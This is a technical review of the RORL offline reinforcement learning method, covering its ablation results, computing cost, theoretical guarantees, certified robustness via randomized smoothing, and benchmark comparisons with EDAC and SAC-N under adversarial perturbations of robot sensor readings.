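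They also built a version that improves the perturbed states by gradient steps, as their mixed-order attacks do. To save time, it used gradients at each training step with a probability of one half. It still took 72.7 seconds per 1,000 steps, compared with 29.6 for random sampling. The two versions produced about equally robust policies, with the gradient version slightly ahead on HalfCheetah and slightly behind on Walker2d.

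This is surprising at first because gradient steps make test-time attacks much stronger. Yang and colleagues suggest that 3 million training steps narrow the gap. An attacker needs a very harmful perturbation at the current step, but training can miss the worst one at one step and find other harmful ones later.

### Which terms do the work

Yang and colleagues removed one term at a time and attacked the resulting policies on the medium Walker2d data. The robust scores, averaged over four training seeds, were:

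| Version | Random noise | Action difference | Action difference, mixed order | Min-Q | Min-Q, mixed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RORL | 94.1 | 90.9 | 56.9 | 71.0 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| No Q smoothing | 92.7 | 91.1 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 40.2 | 68.7 |
| No policy smoothing | 92.8 | 78.7 | 48.6 | 67.1 | 39.3 | 65.3 |
| Penalty at recorded states only | 74.1 | 70.5 | 44.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 | 52.4 |
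| No penalty term | 68.4 | 62.0 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

The penalty on disagreement matters far more than either kind of smoothing. Removing it lowers performance by 26.0 points on average, while removing policy smoothing lowers it by 5.9 and removing Q smoothing by 2.5.

Most of the penalty's benefit comes from applying it at perturbed states as well as recorded ones. With ε_ood = 0, RORL penalizes unfamiliar actions only at recorded states, much as PBRL does, and the average rises from 45.2 to 52.4. Drawing the states from a ball of radius 0.03 around each recorded state adds another 18.8 points. This is the best evidence for the central idea of conservative smoothing, that a method that smooths over perturbed states should also lower their values.

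But the penalty is only partly a defence against attacks. Without it, the score under random noise falls by 25.7 points, almost as much as the average drop across all five attacks, although random noise hardly harms the full method. Much of the penalty's benefit probably comes from making the policy better at walking, which raises its score under every attack. Ten-critic SAC-N is unstable on this dataset even with true observations, with a clean score of 46.7 and a standard deviation of 45.3 across seeds, and RORL without the penalty performs close to it.

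The two smoothing terms have more specific effects. Removing policy smoothing hardly changes the score under random noise, but lowers it by 12.2 points under the sampled action-difference attack, which this term simulates in training. The drop is clearest at radii above 0.2. Policy smoothing therefore appears to be a real defence, though a smaller one than the method's name suggests.

Among the attacks, Q smoothing helps only against the min-Q ones, by 8.8 points with sampling and 3.1 with gradients, and makes no difference to the action-difference scores. The min-Q gains may understate its value, because Yang and colleagues expect min-Q attacks to work better with smooth critics, so the full method probably faced a stronger attack than the version without Q smoothing. In unperturbed tests, Q smoothing also made training more stable and improved the final score.

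The table covers a single dataset, and Yang and colleagues warn that the order of importance may differ on other tasks. It does on HalfCheetah, where they set β_ood to 0 in every run because the minimum over ten critics already made the values pessimistic enough. The term that matters most on Walker2d is thus absent from five of the 15 locomotion datasets in the clean benchmark. On those five, RORL is SAC-N with the two smoothing terms, and the only added pessimism comes from the unequal weights in one of those terms, which has a coefficient of 0.0001.

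Ensemble size matters mainly under attack. On the medium Walker2d data, versions with 6, 8 and 10 critics did about equally well when perturbations were very small, but the version with 10 did considerably better as the radius grew. Someone who chose the ensemble size from clean scores alone would miss this benefit. Adding critics increases the penalty from SAC-N's minimum and should also make the estimate of u steadier, but the experiment does not separate these effects.

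### Tuning and computing cost

RORL adds nine settings to SAC-N, besides the final value of λ and how fast it falls. Two of the nine, β_Q and τ, stay the same across the locomotion tasks. For the clean benchmark, Yang and colleagues searched two values of β_P, three of β_ood, three of each radius and two of n. This makes 252 distinct combinations, because ε_ood has no effect when β_ood is 0. At about a day per run, trying them all with one seed would take one GPU more than eight months, not counting any search over λ.

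The best λ depended strongly on the dataset. Its starting value was 0.1 for Hopper medium-replay, 2 for Hopper medium, 4 for Hopper expert and 5 for Walker2d random. RORL includes no procedure for choosing such settings from the dataset alone, so they are hard to set without a simulator.

Yang and colleagues advise tuning the penalty first, then policy smoothing, then Q smoothing. To save computing time, they suggest dropping Q smoothing and using fewer perturbed states.

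Adroit, a set of D4RL tasks in which a robotic hand handles objects such as a pen or a hammer, required larger changes. Yang and colleagues set β_P as low as 0.01 for data from human demonstrations. They trained for 1 million steps on the expert datasets and 300,000 on the others, instead of 3 million, and lowered the policy's learning rate for some datasets.

For the AntMaze tasks, Yang and colleagues changed the algorithm. They followed Ghasemipour and colleagues in giving each critic its own target instead of SAC-N's shared minimum, dropped Q smoothing, and added a term that makes the policy imitate the recorded actions. On four of the six datasets, they trained the policy to maximize the critics' mean minus four standard deviations. This version scored 96.7 and 90.7 on the two datasets with the smallest maze, but 16.3 and 41.0 on the two with the largest. The locomotion results therefore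 do not show that the same algorithm works across tasks.

Yang and colleagues measured computing cost on the medium Hopper data with a single V100 graphics processor. The totals below extend their times to the 3 million steps of a full locomotion run:

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 steps | Hours for 3 million steps | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-N, ten critics | 12.73 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
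| EDAC | 17.94 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| RORL | 29.56 | 24.6 | 2.1 |
| CQL | 32.40 | 27.0 | 1.4 |
| PBRL | 102.96 | 85.8 | 1.8 |

RORL takes more than twice as long as SAC-N because of the perturbed states. With 256 transitions, 20 perturbed states each and ten critics, the search for Q smoothing needs 51,200 value estimates per step, and the penalty needs another 51,200. An ordinary pass over the recorded pairs needs 2,560. RORL is still much faster than PBRL, which also uses ten critics and samples unfamiliar actions, because RORL evaluates all its critics in parallel.

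When Yang and colleagues added the three terms to SAC-N one at a time, Q smoothing slowed training the most. It was also the least useful term on Walker2d. The terms add computation only during training. The finished policy is a small network with three layers of 256 units, and it needs one pass per action, the same as a policy from SAC-N.

### The limits of RORL's caution

The penalty acts only on states within ε_ood of a recorded state. Suppose the robot's logs stop at 1.02 metres from the cliff, and ε_ood corresponds to 5 centimetres. Training can then lower the value of driving forward at distances down to 0.97 metres. At 0.5 metres, the critics' values and the policy's actions are extrapolations, because no loss term is evaluated there. A larger radius would reach closer to the cliff, but it would also penalize more safe states.

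Even inside the radius, the penalty depends on how much the critics disagree. If all ten extrapolate a value of 100 at 0.98 metres, their standard deviation is zero, so the target stays at 100 even though the true value is 0. The critics can make the same mistake because they share an architecture, a dataset and a Bellman target.

Penalizing disagreement can also steer the policy away from the right action. If the logs contain no hard braking, the critics may disagree about braking as much as about driving on, and the penalty lowers the estimated value of both. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) argues that because offline methods suppress actions outside the data, a policy cannot adapt to disturbances to the robot's actions unless the dataset already contains suitable responses and their outcomes. A robot with a false sensor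 reading may likewise need a recovery movement that is not in the dataset.

RORL is conservative only during training, because the critics, which hold all the information about uncertainty, are not used once the policy is deployed. The Walker2d policy converts any 17 numbers into torques, whether they come from a normal stride or a broken sensor. It cannot flag a suspicious reading, request another measurement or hand control to a safer system. It stops only if stopping is the action it learned for that observation.

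Other researchers treat recognizing unfamiliar inputs as a separate task. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses disagreement between critics to detect unfamiliar situations. In principle, RORL's ten critics could be used the same way. A monitor would run all ten on the current observation and the policy's chosen action, and raise an alarm when the standard deviation of their value estimates exceeded a threshold.

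Such a monitor would probably catch a broken sensor more easily than a careful attacker. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of this kind, treats ensemble disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty about the model and advises against using it as a complete measure of abnormality. If a knee is at 28° and the sensor reads 30°, the reading is false but still an ordinary knee angle. The critics may have been trained on thousands of similar states and give similar values for all of them. An attacker with access to the critics could also search only for false readings on which they agree.

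The same benchmark describes detectors based on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal inputs. A large reconstruction error suggests an abnormal input, but a flexible autoencoder can also reconstruct some abnormal inputs well. For the same reason, it would struggle to detect a false but plausible angle unless it also checked the reading against the preceding ones.

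An alarm would be useful only if the robot could then do something safe. A car can often brake and wait, but a one-legged robot cannot pause mid-hop, and switching off its motors would make it fall.

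## What the theory of conservative smoothing guarantees

Yang and colleagues also analyze a simplified version of RORL in a linear Markov decision process (linear MDP), where learning values reduces to linear regression. They bound the lost return, the gap between the return of the best possible policy and that of the learned one, and conclude that RORL's bound is tighter than PBRL's.

### Linear MDPs and the lower-confidence penalty

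A linear MDP describes each state-action pair by d known numbers, its features φ(s, a). The expected reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features:

expected reward = φ(s, a)ᵀθ

P(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′)

The learner knows the features but not the weights θ and μ(s′). Any finite table of states and actions fits this form, with one feature per state-action pair that equals 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Episodes last H steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting.

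In this setting the correct Bellman target is also a weighted sum of the features, so the learner can estimate its weights from the recorded transitions:

ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) yᵢ, where Λ = Σ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)ᵀ + λI

Each yᵢ is a recorded reward plus the estimated value of the recorded next state. The matrix Λ, the data covariance, measures how much data there are in each direction of feature space. The ridge term λI pulls the weights towards zero and ensures that Λ has an inverse. (This λ is unrelated to the multiplier in RORL's penalty.)

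The lower-confidence penalty is

Γ(s, a) = β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a))

In the tabular case, a state-action pair that occurs n times in the dataset has a penalty Γ of β/√(n + λ). PBRL's uncertainty roughly follows this pattern. The scale β must be large enough that, with high probability, Γ exceeds the estimation error at every pair.

If a dataset for a single decision between two actions contains action A 399 times and action B 24 times, and β = λ = 1, their penalties are 0.05 and 0.2. If their estimated values are 0.6 and 0.7, the lower bounds are 0.55 and 0.5, and the learner picks A. If A is the better action, the learner loses nothing. If B is better, B's true value is at most 0.9 and A's is at least 0.55, so the loss is at most 0.35. In general, the loss is at most twice the penalty of the best action.

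*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* extends this to whole episodes:

lost return ≤ 2 × expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path

With λ = 1, the proof needs β = c d H √log(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of recorded episodes, ξ is the allowed failure probability and c is an unspecified constant. For d = 17 features, H = 1,000 steps, K = 1,000 episodes and ξ = 0.05, β is about 77,000c, although the return cannot exceed 1,000. The bound is more useful for predicting how the loss shrinks with more data. If the data cover the best policy's path well, four times as many episodes roughly halve the bound. The same paper proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor of order β.

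### What smoothing adds to the covariance

PBRL and RORL replace the ridge term with extra training points. In RORL's theory, the covariance has three parts:

Λ_RORL = Λ_data + Λ_ood + Λ_diff

Λ_data comes from the recorded pairs and Λ_ood from the unfamiliar pairs on which the method applies its penalty. Smoothing contributes

Λ_diff = Σ over recorded pairs of the average over ŝ of [φ(ŝ, a) − φ(s, a)] [φ(ŝ, a) − φ(s, a)]ᵀ

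Yang and colleagues prove that if the feature differences around at least one recorded pair span all d dimensions, Λ_diff is positive definite, so adding it increases the covariance in every direction. The inverse covariance is then smaller, which reduces the penalty at every pair and lowers the bound on lost return.

PBRL's covariance matrix lacks the Λ_diff term, and Bai and colleagues assume that their unfamiliar state-action pairs alone cover every direction of the feature space. Yang and colleagues object that this can't be achieved in practice. But their comparison needs PBRL's matrix to be positive definite too, because otherwise PBRL's penalty isn't finite.

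The theory also covers the special case in which the features are the state itself, φ(s, a) = s. If the perturbation of each state coordinate is independent and uniform between −ε and ε, its variance is ε²/3. Over m recorded pairs, smoothing then adds about (mε²/3)I, which acts as a ridge term. With m = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, the ridge strength is about 33.

The table shows the effect in four directions, leaving out Λ_ood. The amount of data is the sum of squares of the recorded states in each direction, which is about 1,000,000 for a normalized sensor reading. The penalties are for a state one unit from zero.

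| Amount of data | Penalty without smoothing | Penalty with smoothing | Share of the true slope in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.001β | 0.001β | 99.997% |
| 100 | 0.10β | 0.09β | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00β | 0.17β | 3% |
| 0 | no finite value | 0.17β | 0% |

Smoothing has little effect where data are plentiful but dominates the estimate where they are scarce. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that smoothing pulls the estimated slope towards zero wherever the data are too sparse to determine it, because a flat function has no smoothing loss.

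### Gaps in the proof

Suppose the true value rises by 10 per unit in the direction where the amount of data is 1. The slope estimated by the smoothed regression is only 0.29. One unit from zero, the estimate is about 9.7 too low on the positive side and 9.7 too high on the negative side. Conservative smoothing is supposed to prevent overestimates like the one on the negative side.

The proof contains a term for this error, but Yang and colleagues treat it as approximately zero, arguing that training makes the value function smooth. The term depends on the difference between the correct Bellman targets at s and ŝ, which include the environment's true rewards and transitions, and training cannot change those. At the cliff edge, the value of driving on differs by about 100 between 1.02 and 0.98 metres.

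An ordinary ridge term causes the same kind of error, which is at most √λ ‖w‖ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where ‖w‖ is the length of the true weight vector. A valid β must therefore grow with √λ. In a direction without data, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) shrinks as 1/√λ, which cancels the growth in β, so with a valid β the uncertainty in that direction would be as large as before.

A second error term is zero because the proof assumes that the target for every unfamiliar state-action pair is its correct Bellman value. Bai and colleagues make the same assumption for PBRL and acknowledge that such targets are impossible to obtain in practice. The actual algorithms therefore use the critic's own estimate minus a penalty.

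The guarantee depends heavily on this assumption. In a finite table with λ = 1, a pair that never occurs in the data has a penalty of β. Sampling it 99 times as an unfamiliar pair would lower the penalty to 0.1β, and more samples would lower it further, although the dataset has not changed. This reduction would beat the proven limit on what any algorithm can achieve with the data, and it is possible because the correct targets supply information that the dataset lacks.

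The condition on feature differences can never hold in a linear MDP. The next-state probabilities sum to 1 for every state-action pair, so summing the weights μ(s′) over all next states gives a vector v with φ(s, a)ᵀv = 1 for every pair. The difference between any two feature vectors is therefore orthogonal to v, so the differences span at most d − 1 of the d dimensions the condition requires. The special case φ(s, a) = s falls outside the setting for the same reason, and it also gives every action in a state the same value.

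This flaw can be repaired by assuming that the differences span the d − 1 dimensions other than v. The recorded pairs always provide data in the direction v, so the full covariance still has an inverse. RORL's penalty is then never larger than PBRL's, though the two may be equal at some pairs.

Even the weaker condition can fail. Suppose the feature vector lists the state's coordinates followed by the action's. Smoothing changes the state but keeps the recorded action fixed, so the feature differences are zero in every action coordinate. In that case, smoothing adds no information about unfamiliar actions, which are the main difficulty in offline learning.

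Yang and colleagues argue that a neural network will usually meet their condition because its features are random and nonlinear enough. They describe a gradient penalty that would keep the features sensitive to the state, but RORL's losses do not include it. The smoothing loss works against the condition because a network can reduce that loss by making its features less sensitive to the state.

The simplified objective also differs from the algorithm in important ways. It averages the smoothing loss over perturbed states instead of taking the worst one, and it penalizes rises and drops in value equally. It weights the smoothing loss by 1, while RORL uses 0.0001. With RORL's weight, the ridge strength in the special case falls from 33 to about 0.003, which is negligible compared with even a single typical transition. The simplified objective also omits policy smoothing, the term that deals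 directly with false readings.

### A guarantee for true observations

Even a flawless version of the theorem would not guarantee robustness to attacks, because both policies in the definition of lost return observe the true state. The perturbed states appear only as training points for the critic, never as inputs to the policy in use.

In the cliff example, the best policy for true observations starts braking at exactly 1 metre. It loses no return, so it satisfies every bound of this kind, but a sensor error of 5 centimetres can send the robot over the edge.

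The bound of Zhang and colleagues covers false observations, but it needs a limit on how much they change the policy's action distribution, which RORL's theory does not provide. The policy in the theorem always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change in the state can switch it from one action to another.

### Certified returns

Certification proves a lower bound on the return of a trained policy under every attack within a given budget. Randomized smoothing can provide such a bound by adding fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before the policy receives it. This noise is still added when the policy is in use, whereas RORL applies its smoothing only during training.

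The noise prevents an attack from completely changing the policy's behaviour, because many noisy readings are almost as likely with the attack as without it. For example, if a sensor reads 28 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, an attacker who shifts the reading to 30 moves the centre of the bell curve by only one standard deviation.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a guarantee for whole episodes. Let p be the probability that the noisy policy achieves some result, such as finishing without a fall, when there is no attack. Under attack, the probability is at least

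Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The budget B is the square root of the sum of squares of all the changes the attacker makes during the episode. If the robot finishes 95% of its noisy episodes, the guarantee is 87% for B = 0.5σ, 74% for B = σ and 36% for B = 2σ.

The difficult part of the proof is handling attackers who adapt, for example by waiting until the noise pushes the robot off balance before using their budget. Kumar and colleagues show that the bound still holds, and that the worst case is an attacker who uses the entire budget to change one number in the first observation. They also construct an environment in which the loss equals the bound, so a better guarantee would need assumptions about the task.

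Kumar and colleagues bound the expected return by applying the formula to every possible threshold. Suppose a policy always earns 0, 50 or 100, with a 0.95 probability of earning at least 50 and a 0.8 probability of earning 100. Its expected return is 50 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.8 = 87.5. For B = 0.5σ, the two probabilities fall no lower than 0.87 and 0.63, so the expected return is at least about 75. The probabilities are unknown in practice, so Kumar and colleagues estimated them from 10,000 episodes and allowed for sampling error at 95% confidence.

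Kumar and colleagues tested agents trained with noise on two control tasks, CartPole and Mountain Car, and two Atari games. On CartPole and a one-point version of Pong, the certified return was higher than what undefended agents earned under attack. The certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong. The noisy agents also did much better under a real attack than their certificates guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack weak.

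The budget covers the whole episode, so it restricts an attacker far more than the attacks on RORL do. On Walker2d, an attacker who shifts all 17 readings by 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps uses a budget of 0.1 × √17,000, or about 13. A certificate with B = σ would need noise 13 times the normal spread of each reading, and no policy could walk with that much noise. With a more tolerable σ of 0.2, B = σ covers a constant shift of only 0.0015 per reading.

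### Certificates for cautious objectives

Later work generalizes these bounds. *CROP* (2021) certifies percentiles of the return as well as its expectation, which is useful when the average would obscure occasional very low returns. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) uses convex optimization to find the lowest expected return among all distributions of episodes within a certain distance of the distribution without an attack. Its bounds are tighter than those from the threshold approach, and it also covers attacks on actions.

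Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to objectives that penalize variation. For a random return X, they certify

(1/b) log E[exp(bX)] ≈ mean of X + (b/2) × variance of X

A negative b expresses risk aversion, and b near 0 gives the ordinary expected return. With b = −0.8, a return that is equally likely to be 0 or 2.2 is worth about 0.67, less than a guaranteed return of 1, even though its mean is 1.1.

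The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the policy with Gaussian noise on its observations and record the returns.
2. Convert the attacker's budget into a limit on how far the distribution of episodes can move.
3. Find the worst distribution within that limit, a problem that reduces to a convex optimization over two numbers.
4. Estimate the resulting bound from a larger set of episodes and subtract a margin for sampling error, at 99% confidence.

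For a budget ε on the sum of absolute changes, the second step limits the total variation distance to 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. Li and colleagues derive this limit by assuming that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' proof justifies that assumption for Gaussian noise by showing that spreading the budget over later observations cannot move the distribution any further.

The limit on total variation distance grows quickly with the budget ε. Li and colleagues used σ = 0.05 on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with budgets of up to 1. At that σ, the limit is 0.38 for ε = 0.05, 0.68 for ε = 0.1 and 0.95 for ε = 0.2. A policy that lands safely in 95% of episodes would have a certified success rate of 57% at ε = 0.05, 27% at ε = 0.1 and zero at ε = 0.2. The formula of Kumar and colleagues would guarantee 74% at ε = 0.05, so the guarantee based on total variation is weaker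 than it could be.

Li and colleagues also tested CartPole with σ = 0.2 and a machine-replacement problem with σ = 0.5, where wear ranges from 0 to 10. In each case they trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion and compared the policies' certificates. Risk-averse training generally gave higher bounds than ordinary training, especially for large budgets, even when they certified the ordinary expected return. On Lunar Lander, the bounds improved as the training value of b went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8, and the other two tasks showed the same rise and fall.

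The machine problem suggests why. Maintenance costs 2 before the machine fails and 5 afterwards, and the best policy is to repair once wear passes a threshold. A risk-averse policy has a lower threshold. Suppose wear is 8.4 but is measured as 7.9. An operator who repairs at 8 leaves the machine running, while one who repairs at 6 correctly repairs it at either reading. Braking early at the cliff works for the same reason. An operator who is too cautious pays for unnecessary repairs.

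Li and colleagues report no tests on a policy trained from a fixed dataset, and Yang and colleagues did not certify RORL. Such a policy could be certified in principle, because a certificate does not depend on how the policy was trained. In practice, estimating the bound takes thousands of episodes in the environment or an accurate simulator, and offline learning is meant for cases where neither is available.

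## Attacked benchmarks: RORL against EDAC and SAC-N

RORL has no robustness certificate, so the evidence for its robustness comes from simulated trials. Yang and colleagues first measured RORL's performance with true observations on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets. They then attacked RORL policies trained on three of those datasets, along with policies from EDAC and SAC-N.

### Scores with true observations

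The 15 datasets cover five grades of data for each of three robots. The table averages the normalized scores by robot and includes SAC-N at the ensemble sizes An and colleagues chose. Yang and colleagues left those SAC-N results out of their comparison.

| Method | Critics | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | All 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | 10 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 85.7 |
| EDAC, as published | 10 or 50 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 85.2 | 82.9 |
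| SAC-N, as published | 10 to 500 | 74.3 | 90.8 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| PBRL | 10 | 59.7 | 84.8 | 78.8 | 74.4 |
| EDAC, reproduced | 10 | 69.8 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 71.2 |
| CQL | 2 | 63.2 | 71.4 | 76.0 | 70.2 |
| SAC-N, reproduced | 10 | 73.8 | 27.4 | 51.1 | 50.8 |
| Behaviour cloning | none | 43.8 | 47.2 | 58.3 | 49.7 |

Both groups used a corrected version of the datasets, so these scores differ from those published with the original release.

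RORL leads the published EDAC results by only 2.8 points. It scores higher on 14 of the 15 datasets, but the gap exceeds the larger of the two methods' standard deviations on only eight. Nearly all of the lead comes from Hopper and Walker2d, and the largest gap is on the medium Walker2d data, where RORL scores 102.4 and EDAC 92.5. On HalfCheetah, the published SAC-N scores slightly higher than both.

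Tuning may explain part of this lead. An and colleagues chose EDAC's settings from at most nine combinations of three ensemble sizes and three diversity weights, while RORL's search covered 252 combinations. Picking the best result from a larger search tends to raise the reported score even if two methods are equally good.

RORL has a clearer advantage in the number of critics it needs. It reaches this level on every robot with ten, while EDAC used up to 50 and SAC-N up to 500. With ten critics, SAC-N averages barely more than behaviour cloning. On Hopper, this ten-critic version scores 102.9 on the medium-replay data, which come from many policies, but only about 1 on the medium and expert data, which each come from a single policy.

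The reproduction of EDAC, which uses ten critics, averages 11.7 points less than the published EDAC. Ensemble size can't explain the whole gap, because nearly half of it comes from HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where An and colleagues also used ten critics. Most of that half comes from two datasets. On the random HalfCheetah data, the reproduction scored 13.4 and the original scored 28.4. On the expert Walker2d data, the reproduction scored 57.8, with a standard deviation of 55.7, and the original scored 115.1.

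Yang and colleagues set EDAC's diversity weight to 1 by default, whereas An and colleagues used 0 on the first of these datasets and 5 on the second. Unsuitable weights and the smaller ensemble on Hopper probably both weakened the reproduction.

PBRL, another ensemble method, outperforms RORL overall on Adroit's robotic-hand tasks, averaging 46.8 over 12 datasets to RORL's 41.0 and EDAC's 22.0. EDAC averaged 17.7 to RORL's 9.6 on the eight datasets based on human demonstrations, but 30.6 to RORL's 103.8 on the four expert datasets. An and colleagues had tuned EDAC only for the demonstration data, so its near-zero scores on three of the expert datasets may partly reflect poor settings.

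On the AntMaze tasks, the modified version of RORL averages 65.1 over six datasets, slightly more than IQL's 63.0. The comparison does not include EDAC or SAC-N.

### Scores under attack

Yang and colleagues trained policies on the medium data for each robot and attacked them at radii up to 0.3. They ran ten episodes for each of four training seeds. If a knee angle has a standard deviation of 0.4 radians, the largest radius allows an error of about 7 degrees.

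EDAC and SAC-N each had ten critics. The robust scores, which average over all radii, were:

| Robot and method | Random noise | Action difference | Action difference, mixed order | Min-Q | Min-Q, mixed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, RORL | 94.1 | 91.0 | 56.9 | 71.0 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| Walker2d, EDAC | 95.1 | 68.3 | 37.2 | 62.1 | 35.9 | 59.7 |
| Walker2d, SAC-N | 48.2 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 29.2 | 18.5 | 31.2 |
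| Hopper, RORL | 84.8 | 78.4 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 34.7 | 60.7 |
| Hopper, EDAC | 72.2 | 69.7 | 45.5 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 49.9 |
| Hopper, SAC-N | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| HalfCheetah, RORL | 58.6 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 43.5 | 28.2 | 43.6 |
| HalfCheetah, EDAC | 59.2 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 38.1 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC-N | 60.1 | 45.6 | 34.2 | 39.8 | 25.7 | 41.1 |

RORL has the highest average score on every robot. It leads EDAC by 11.5 points on Walker2d, 10.8 on Hopper and 3.6 on HalfCheetah. Under the weighted score, which gives more weight to larger perturbation radii, the leads are 16.0, 10.7 and 5.0. RORL's advantage therefore grows with the size of the perturbation on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

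Under random noise, however, EDAC is slightly ahead of RORL on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and SAC-N is ahead of both on HalfCheetah. These results give no reason to prefer RORL for an ordinary noisy sensor on either robot.

On Walker2d, RORL leads by 22.7 points under the sampled action-difference attack and by 8.9 under the sampled min-Q attack. RORL's policy loss simulates the action-difference attack during training, so the larger lead comes from a test that closely resembles the training.

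This pattern does not hold on Hopper, where RORL leads EDAC by 12.6 points under random noise, more than under either version of the action-difference attack. RORL's advantage on Hopper seems to come more from a generally steadier gait than from specific robustness to adversarial attacks.

Yang and colleagues conclude that random noise is an ineffective attack on ensemble methods. Their conclusion fits the results on Walker2d and HalfCheetah better than those on Hopper, where EDAC with ten critics scored 103.6 with true observations but averaged 72.2 under random noise.

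RORL is still far from withstanding the strongest attack, mixed-order min-Q. Under this attack it averages 43.3 on Walker2d, 34.7 on Hopper and 28.2 on HalfCheetah, including small radii at which the attack has little effect. The weighted scores are lower, at 26.7, 21.1 and 17.7.

### Ensemble size and tuning

Using ten critics for every method makes the ensembles equal in size, but it puts some methods further from their intended settings than others. The next table compares the original results with Yang and colleagues' reproductions on the same three medium datasets. All results use true observations.

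| Method and robot | Critics in the original | Original score | Score with ten critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC, HalfCheetah | 10 | 65.9 | 64.1 |
| EDAC, Walker2d | 10 | 92.5 | 87.6 |
| EDAC, Hopper | 50 | 101.6 | 103.6 |
| SAC-N, HalfCheetah | 10 | 67.5 | 64.9 |
| SAC-N, Walker2d | 20 | 87.9 | 46.7 |
| SAC-N, Hopper | 500 | 100.3 | 0.8 |

Restricting EDAC to ten critics matters less than it first appears. An and colleagues also used ten critics on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and a diversity weight of 1 on all three of these datasets. On Hopper, EDAC with ten critics scored slightly higher than the original with 50.

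That does not show EDAC would be equally robust at both sizes. In RORL's own tests on Walker2d, ensemble size hardly affected the scores until the perturbations became large. EDAC with 50 critics might therefore do better on Hopper under attack. Its memory use is modest, so adding it to the study would have been practical.

SAC-N degrades much more under attack. Its attacked scores on Hopper don't measure robustness, because with ten critics it fails there even without perturbations. A fair test on Hopper would need the ensemble of 500 critics.

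On Walker2d, ten-critic SAC-N has a clean score of 46.7 with a standard deviation of 45.3 over four seeds. These figures are consistent with two seeds learning to walk and scoring about 92, and two failing and scoring about 1. If the failed policies also scored about 1 under attack, the two working policies would have an average robust score of about 61. That is close to EDAC's 59.7 and about 10 points below RORL, compared with the 40-point gap between SAC-N and RORL in the table. Most of that gap would then come from failed SAC-N training runs. The 20-critic version does not seem to have this problem, since its published clean score has a standard deviation of only 0.2.

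HalfCheetah is the fairest comparison with SAC-N, because ten is the original ensemble size and training is stable. RORL does not use its penalty on disagreement for this robot, so the comparison also isolates the effect of the two smoothing terms. They raise the average robust score by 2.5 points. They increase the score by between 2.5 and 3.9 points under each of the four attacks and lower it by 1.5 under random noise. The overall benefit is small, and the comparison does not test smoothing combined with the penalty.

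The tuning also favours RORL, because Yang and colleagues chose new smoothing radii for RORL in the attack study but left EDAC at its standard settings. EDAC has no smoothing radius to adjust, but a different diversity weight or a larger ensemble might have made it more robust.

The new radii probably also reduce RORL's performance with true observations. On Walker2d, its weighted and unweighted scores under random noise are both 94.1, which suggests that noise up to 0.3 hardly affects the policy and that its clean score is about 94. The version with smaller radii scored 102.4 in the clean benchmark. By the same reasoning, EDAC's clean score in the attack study was about 95, so RORL's clean lead on this dataset seems to disappear when it is trained for large attacks.

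Yang and colleagues report no standard deviations for the robust scores, which come from four seeds. RORL's leads of more than 10 points over EDAC on Walker2d and Hopper are therefore more convincing than its 3.6-point lead on HalfCheetah.

None of the attacks plans over a whole episode. A learned adversary could lower all the scores and might change the methods' ranking.

### Smaller radii and swapped critics

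Yang and colleagues ran two further experiments that address some of these objections. The first deals with the objection that the clean and attacked results came from different RORL policies. They took the policies from the clean benchmark, which were trained with radii of at most 0.01, and attacked them on six datasets at radii up to 0.05. For the knee angle above, a radius of 0.05 is an error of about 1 degree.

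RORL kept the highest score within a certain range of perturbations, and the scores of EDAC and SAC-N fell faster on most of the datasets and attacks. A single RORL policy can combine a high clean score with some protection against small errors. This protection may matter more in practice than the policy's behaviour at a perturbation scale of 0.3. However, EDAC and SAC-N again had ten critics, and EDAC used a diversity weight of 1 on all six datasets.

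The second experiment swapped the critics that guide the min-Q attack, which widened RORL's lead on Walker2d at the largest radius from 37.3 to 51.2 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that EDAC's value function is not smooth and can mislead the attacker, and that RORL's smoother function guides the attack better.

EDAC's diversity term may contribute to this because it pushes the critics' action gradients in different directions, which makes their average shorter. The min-Q attack uses the average of the critics' estimates, so its signal about which change of action would do the most harm may be weak. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

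The result favours RORL, but RORL's lead under the sampled min-Q attack averages only 8.9 points over all radii, so the 37.3-point lead at the largest radius is not typical. The swap does not apply to random noise or the action-difference attack, because neither uses a critic.

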